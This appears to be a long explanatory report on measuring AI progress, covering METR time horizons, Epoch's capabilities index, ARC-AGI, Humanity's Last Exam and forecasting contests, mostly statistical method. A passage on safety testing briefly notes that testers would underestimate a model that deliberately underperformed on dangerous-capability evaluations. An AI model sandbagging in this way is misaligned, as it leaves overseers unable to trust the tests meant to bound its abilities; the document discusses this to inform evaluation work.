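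Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. He estimated that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 25% to 40% lower without the noise, but he puts little weight on the exact figure. When he added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a simpler check, he counted every task over eight hours as eight hours long, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

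Another correction raises the horizons by accounting for people who attempt a task and fail, whom METR ignores. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after six. METR would record a length of two hours, although a typical professional would probably need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the correction raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, this correction and Barry's would largely cancel out.

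### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's chart shows horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI systems. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend to fit the data, as long as it never went down.

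The fitted line is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So on average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. A slight improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

Mental age has a similar flaw, since a year of mental growth is a bigger step at six than at fourteen. Both scales have units with a clear meaning, but equal steps on them do not represent equal differences in ability.

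Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves with the straight-line version on task families left out of the fitting. Their curves predicted success better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems the two versions nearly coincide, so the flat stretch affects the history of the trend more than the latest estimates.

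They also calculated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to fit METR's, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Oddly, they matched more closely than the improved horizons did. The straight-line formula seems to measure general ability on the suite quite well, but its conversion to minutes is somewhat wrong in one region.

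This is reassuring about the chart as a record of progress on these tasks, but less so about extrapolating from it. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line with human time beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, a small improvement in AI would look like a leap, and if it steepens, the trend would seem to stall. Human time can also fail entirely as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it poorly predicted AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

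### Horizons and doubling times

ErnestScribbler found that the trend was much more certain than the individual horizons. If everyone METR timed had been slower or faster by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become 28 hours or 5. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

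Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the longest tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. The public data are not enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the missing data.

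The doubling time is less secure when the tasks themselves change. METR calculated it for both of its suites:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row matches so closely partly because METR reused the oldest models' original horizons instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

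Time horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially, with a doubling time somewhere between three and six months in recent years. On both suites, growth has been faster since 2024 than over the whole period.

### What longer tasks cost

A talent search can raise its ceiling by using a test written for older students, but METR has to build harder tasks itself and then find people to do them. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Some of the attempts would also fail. Even on Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

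Long tasks may also turn out to be collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants tasks in which every step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complicated system. Cotra argues that such tasks are common among those that take an hour and rare among those that take a month. Splitting the debugging of one failing test between several people is nearly impossible, but a team can divide up a month-long software project and often benefits from doing so.

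If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the parts. Human time would then be a poor measure of difficulty beyond that point. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. This would stop a project from counting as harder merely because it has many independent parts, but timing whole teams would presumably cost even more.

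### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

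The best systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these systems and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, citing The Information. This is between METR's earlier figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the exponential trend has continued without a clear change of pace. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 40 hours in a little over six months.

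Cotra's forecasts give an idea of how surprising this is. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. A working week is well above her January forecast but well below her revised one. The comparison is rough because the suite has changed and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. If those estimates are as unreliable as the ones Barry examined, about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 4.

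METR also tested AI systems on work that can't be graded automatically. In one task, the systems designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. METR rated the best recent systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth running. In another task, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

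One likely reason for the difference is how companies train these systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for correct results, so it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the kind of work AI systems learn most easily. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that AI systems fell short on them.

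Results from inside AI companies show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported two days before METR's update that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds that, at the 80% level, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

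Naam's multiples depend on an extra step, because the extrapolations he criticises convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. But METR's description of its method gives reason to expect the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and the people it times start without background knowledge. An employee's two-hour task may rely on months of conversations and familiarity with the code, which an AI system often lacks. METR found in 2025 that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

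Longer tasks of the old kind would not close this gap. For work that people have to judge, METR would need graders as well as professionals to time, and the graders would have to agree on what counts as success for a 50% success rate to be meaningful. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

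## Epoch's index and the linking of easy and hard benchmarks

METR's chart depended on one set of tasks, so it became unreliable once the best AI systems could complete almost all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead combines dozens of existing benchmarks, both easy old ones and hard new ones, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind.

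No single benchmark could cover the whole range of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later systems o1 and o3 would both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index uses the two-parameter model from item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

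expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, systems go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short stretch of the scale, so the slope is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale:

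| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems near its own level better, but it also saturates sooner.

The scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling those values and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and estimated everything else relative to it.

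The calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Testing every system on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, and others from outside sources that tested systems under varying conditions. The calculation did not use release dates or figures for computing power, so it does not automatically give newer systems higher scores.

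### How one system links two benchmarks

Schools have a similar problem when they want to follow children's progress over many years. A third-grade mathematics test is too easy for most eighth graders, and an eighth-grade test is too hard for most third graders. Test publishers can connect the grades in a chain by repeating some questions in the tests for neighbouring grades, or by giving some children both tests. Epoch uses the second method to link benchmarks, with AI systems in place of the children.

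Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On benchmark X, system A scores 50% and system B scores 90%. On the harder benchmark Y, B scores 20% and system C scores 60%. A and C have no benchmark in common.

With a slope of 1, a system's distance above a benchmark's difficulty is the natural logarithm of its odds of success. On X, that distance is ln(50/50) = 0 for A and ln(90/10) = 2.2 for B, so B is 2.2 units above A. On Y, it is ln(20/80) = −1.4 for B and ln(60/40) = 0.4 for C, so C is 1.8 units above B. C is therefore about 4.0 units above A. The formula predicts that A would score about 3% on Y and C about 98% on X, so neither benchmark alone would have measured the gap between A and C well.

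The result depends heavily on B's score on X, which is the closest of the four to a ceiling. The table shows how the gap changes with that score. It also gives the standard error of the gap if each benchmark has 100 equally hard questions:

| B's score on X | C's lead over A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| 98% | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 100% | no finite estimate | – |

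Raising B's score on X from 90% to 95% adds about 0.75 units to the gap, while raising A's from 50% to 55% subtracts only 0.2. A few careless mistakes by B, or a few errors in the answer key, would change the estimated distance between two other systems.

The comparison also depends on the slopes. If Y's slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put C only 3.1 units above A. These three systems' scores can't determine which slope is right, because only B has scores on both benchmarks. A second such system would show how quickly performance changes on Y compared with X. Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a typical comparison depends on many such links. They also left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

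Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists as one of the index's advantages that it can compare systems that share no benchmark. A test publisher can choose which questions or children to share between grades, but Epoch mostly relies on whatever scores exist. Links to the newest benchmarks are weak because most systems score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

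### How well the scale fits

The formula predicts a system's scores fairly well from its capability. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. However, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Such unevenness is a problem for any single scale. Ho and colleagues knew that real ability has more dimensions, but chose one number per system for simplicity.

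METR's time horizons provide a more independent check, since Ho and colleagues did not use them to build the scale. They took about 60% of the systems with known horizons, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. On this line, a system one unit higher in capability has a horizon about 40 times as long. The agreement is encouraging, but both measures include programming, so it is only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

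*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, repeated part of its analysis with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. Two of its results kept the same direction. This is a weak check, because two indices can rank systems in the same order but put different distances between them.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to measure progress, and estimated that the best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A line with one bend fitted the data better, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar speed-up in several measures, at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

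To test how reliably their method detects accelerations, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data. When they doubled the pace of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they kept the pace constant, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

### The index in late 2026

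Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index with 41 benchmarks. Epoch now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two systems therefore have no margin of error, and every other system's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The estimates now come from a Bayesian model, which starts with broad assumptions about each quantity and updates them with the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified margins of error as one reason for the change. Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each system. It includes a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, which excludes systems tested only on benchmarks far too easy or too hard for them.

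Perfect scores remain a problem because the new model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI would put a system about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would put it 22 points above. The 11-point difference is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A system's other scores limit the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of replacement value still matters.

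Mistakes in a benchmark can have the opposite effect. If 3% of its answers are wrong, a flawless system scores 97%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that score puts the system only 3.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark can't measure any improvement beyond that.

### Whether Anthropic's progress doubled

In November 2026 METR used a version of the index to assess whether AI had started to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on internal data that outsiders don't normally see. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

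The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI values are not comparable with Epoch's.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates:

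| Measure | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which weakens the links at the top of the scale. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge how much it adds.

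The estimate depends partly on which models are included. Adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement). dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well.

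The cause is also in dispute. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's pace on Epoch's public index roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same training method as OpenAI, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the public scores are consistent with either explanation.

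### Why "twice as fast" needs equal units

An index only has to put systems in the right order to show that one is better than another. But it can show that progress has doubled only if a unit near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a unit lower down, and a good fit to the benchmark scores doesn't show that it does.

Suppose the capability of a company's best system is 0 at first, 1 after a year and 3 after two years. Capability rose by one unit in the first year and two in the second, so the pace of improvement doubled. Suppose we then add 1 to every capability and difficulty, none of which is below zero, and take the base-2 logarithm of each result. The three capabilities become 0, 1 and 2, and the pace is constant. If we rewrite the formula to match the new numbers, it predicts the same score for every system on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show which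 scale is right.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. If the odds used to triple each year, a doubled pace means they now rise ninefold. But the scale is a convention chosen to keep the formula simple, and it doesn't establish that a ninefold rise is really twice as large an improvement as a threefold one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artefact, because people design benchmarks in response to the systems that exist.

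One remedy is to tie the scale to something outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, which does this for reading, as a precedent for METR's use of human working time. They note that giving up such an anchor lets Epoch combine many more benchmarks but makes its index harder to interpret. But an anchor doesn't make the units equal, as the flat stretch in METR's data showed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. She reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Whether progress is measured as 1.5 or 2 times the earlier rate could depend on the choice of scale as well as on the company's progress.

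But unequal units probably don't explain the whole change at Anthropic. If the scale were stretched at the level Anthropic's models reached in late 2025, other companies' progress should also have seemed to speed up as their models passed through that level. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after it changed in 2024. Comparing how long two companies took to get from one score to another doesn't require equal units, because relabelling the scale doesn't change those times. Such comparisons are therefore safer than comparing one company's pace on two different parts of the scale, though they still need accurate scores.

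### Choosing questions near a system's level

Linking makes better use of existing scores, while adaptive testing uses questions more efficiently by giving each test-taker mainly those near its own level. The digital SAT adapts once, halfway through, but a computer can adapt a test after every answer.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI systems, first using many systems' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and slope. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The program starts with an estimate of the new system's ability, picks the unused question expected to give the most information at that level, records whether the answer is right, updates the estimate and repeats. With slopes included, the information from a question is slope² × P × (1 − P), where P is again the chance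 of a correct answer. The program therefore tends to pick questions the system has about an even chance of answering correctly and, among those, questions with steep slopes.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions, all with a slope of 1, whose difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5. The table gives the standard error for three systems. For the adaptive test, it assumes that the program has already found the right level:

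| System's ability | 50 random questions | 50 adaptive questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

For the system at 3, fifty well-chosen questions are as informative as about 140 random ones. Needing fewer questions matters when each one costs money to run, or when researchers want to test a model repeatedly during training, which was Hofmann and colleagues' main interest.

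The program soon runs out of harder questions to give the system at 10. Even the full bank measures that system about four times less precisely than fifty adaptive questions measure the system at 3.

Hofmann and colleagues describe what happens when a bank contains questions that none of the systems used for calibration could answer. The program will quickly send a stronger system to these questions, but the calibration results don't show which are slightly beyond the older systems and which are far beyond them. They therefore recommend regularly updating the difficulties with results from newer systems. Until some system solves a few of these questions and fails others, there is no evidence for ranking them by difficulty.

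## Successor benchmarks and tests without a human answer key

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to write a harder one. This has happened twice in the ARC-AGI series, which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, describes every version in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) as "easy for humans, hard for AI". ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People need about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

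### From 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months

The table combines early results from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | May 2025 | 34.5% | 3.0% | – |
| OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
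| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 was too hard at its release to rank existing systems. o3 and o3-mini were 18.5 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 but tied on ARC-AGI-2, whose designers treat any score below 5% as noise. Eighteen months later, ARC-AGI-1 was too easy to separate ten entries on ARC Prize's list, which all scored exactly 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous.

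ARC Prize kept running the old version alongside the new one, so the versions can still be compared. Systems like Claude Haiku 5.5, which score well away from both 0% and 100% on the first two versions, connect them as Epoch's index requires.

It is less clear how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came from better reasoning. The foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, although nobody had told it the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

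### Games that people could solve and machines couldn't

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. At launch, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, while people could solve every game.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A system earns credit for a level according to how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline:

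credit = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that finishes a level in twice the human number of actions gets 25% for it. ARC Prize stops an attempt after five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels carry more weight in the total. Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% therefore means that it completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight, which is poor, but not as poor as 0.5% sounds.

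The human figure overstates how well a typical person does. The foundation tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it if at least two finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. These results total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. In two of the games, only two people finished. The earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, had the same gap between what people can solve and what a typical person scores. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC's website gives average human performance on it as 60%.

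The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" and objects that the scoring can't register superhuman play. The objection to the scoring is correct, but the charge of p-hacking goes too far, since a system that can finish at most an eighth of the weighted levels is far behind people who complete whole games 42% of the time.

ARC-AGI-3 was fairly hard for individual people and trivial for people as a group, while AI systems scored at the floor. The level at which a test stops separating people is a poor guide to the level at which it will stop separating AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 people attempted the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the tasks that were hard for them were not the ones that were hard for AI systems.

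### One system at 70% and 100%

Scores stayed near the floor for about four months. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 100% in November. The two Astra results used a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. On the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

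Both setups are defensible. One reason to use the adapter is that people remember what they were thinking a move ago without writing it down. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should cope with it. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard setup, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% on ARC Prize's list, which mixes setups.

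The setup also matters for measuring progress. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% means comparing two setups as well as two models. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* refers to this problem (a harness is the software around a model). OpenAI had already found that retaining the reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which is still a large improvement.

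In April 2026, ARC Prize also changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who finished. The foundation puts the overall effect at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level could be large. For example, if the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a system that took 40 would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one.

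With the adapter, the test is now close to useless for ranking the best systems. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with six amounts of reasoning, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra reasoning may matter less when the model remembers more, but scores this close to the maximum would also compress a difference between two very strong systems. GPT-6 Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, and a system that used 80% fewer would get the same score.

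Until a system finds the shortest solution to every level, the action counts still hold some information that the score leaves out. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as discover hidden rules. Its scores will presumably again not be comparable with those of the previous version, because a percentage for invention has no obvious relation to a percentage for efficiency in small games.

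### Why safety researchers need tests that AI systems fail

A saturated benchmark is an inconvenience for most purposes, but in safety testing it can remove the evidence that a system is harmless. Developers often justify releasing a model by showing that it can't do something dangerous, such as carrying out a major cyberattack on its own. They can't safely let it try, so they test it on easier tasks that any system with the dangerous ability should be able to do.

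Suppose a system capable of the attack would solve at least 60% of 50 such tasks. If a model solves only 10, the chance that it has the ability and was unlucky is about one in 100 million. If it solves all 50, it may have the dangerous ability or may be just good enough for the easier tasks, so the test can no longer rule out the ability.

Anthropic had used a set of tests to show that its earlier models had not reached the next threshold in its safety policy. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. They knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and their opinions are harder for outsiders to check than a failed task. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity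 benchmark, so that benchmark can't establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the system to perform at its best. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had written around it. If the game had been a test for a dangerous skill, the first result would have been badly misleading. Testers would also underestimate a model that deliberately underperformed.

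### Exams whose answers people must write

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to write a test that would stay difficult as AI systems improved. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, with about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in fields from classics to organic chemistry. Leading systems scored below 10% at first. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% without tools, and later models have presumably scored higher.

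The starting scores were low partly because the organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This filter also raises the proportion of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions are faulty in this way, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submitted questions, the models miss 19 sound ones and are marked wrong on all 5 faulty ones, so about 21% of the questions that pass the filter are faulty. Reviewers then have to find them, in subjects that few people understand.

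Some errors evidently got through. In 2025 researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' follow-up put the figure at about 18%. If the lower estimate is right, a flawless system would score about 82% in these subjects, and a system that scored 95% would have to be matching wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the answer key.

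Better reviewing can fix the errors, but the exam is still limited to questions whose writers know the answers. The whole exam is far beyond any one person, since nobody knows both Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy at that level. But a system that knew everything the exam's 1,000 authors know would get the same score as one that knew much more. The hardest tier of FrontierMath seems to have reached this ceiling, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it.

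### Unsolved problems

An exam doesn't need an answer key if people can recognise a correct answer. Mathematical proofs are the best example, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, an October 2026 paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could be substantially faster as lists grow. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and they had assumed it needed about n³ steps for n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska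 Williams simplified and strengthened it.

For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes as long as before. The result matters because specialists had tried and failed to get the exponent below 2 at all. It also shows another weakness of answer keys, which is that they can be wrong. If an examiner had asked in September whether 3SUM could be solved in substantially fewer than n² steps, the expected answer would probably have been no.

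Solving an open problem is strong evidence that a system, with whatever help it had, can do something experts had not managed, but it is much less useful for ranking systems. Nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, and the number of successes depends on how many problems a company tries and how much computing power it uses. A failure is weak evidence that a system lacks ability, because the problem may have no solution of the kind the system is looking for. Once someone publishes a proof, it can enter the training data of every later model, so each problem is a fair test only once. Researchers could avoid this by giving several systems the same batch of problems on the same day.

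Problems with a numerical record allow finer comparisons. A system that lowered the 3SUM exponent to 1.9 would improve on 1.9992, even if nobody knew the true minimum. That minimum is a ceiling, and two systems that reached it would tie. Open problems can test only work whose results people or computers can check, which excludes choosing a good research direction.

### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting test, examiners score predictions against later events instead of an answer key. Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month's inflation rate, and the examiners don't have to forecast as well as the contestants.

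Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares people and AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, the professionals had led by 20 points. Metaculus's usual score for such comparisons is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave the actual outcome. On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did (33% instead of 27%, for example), and a 0.26-point lead means a probability 0.3% higher.

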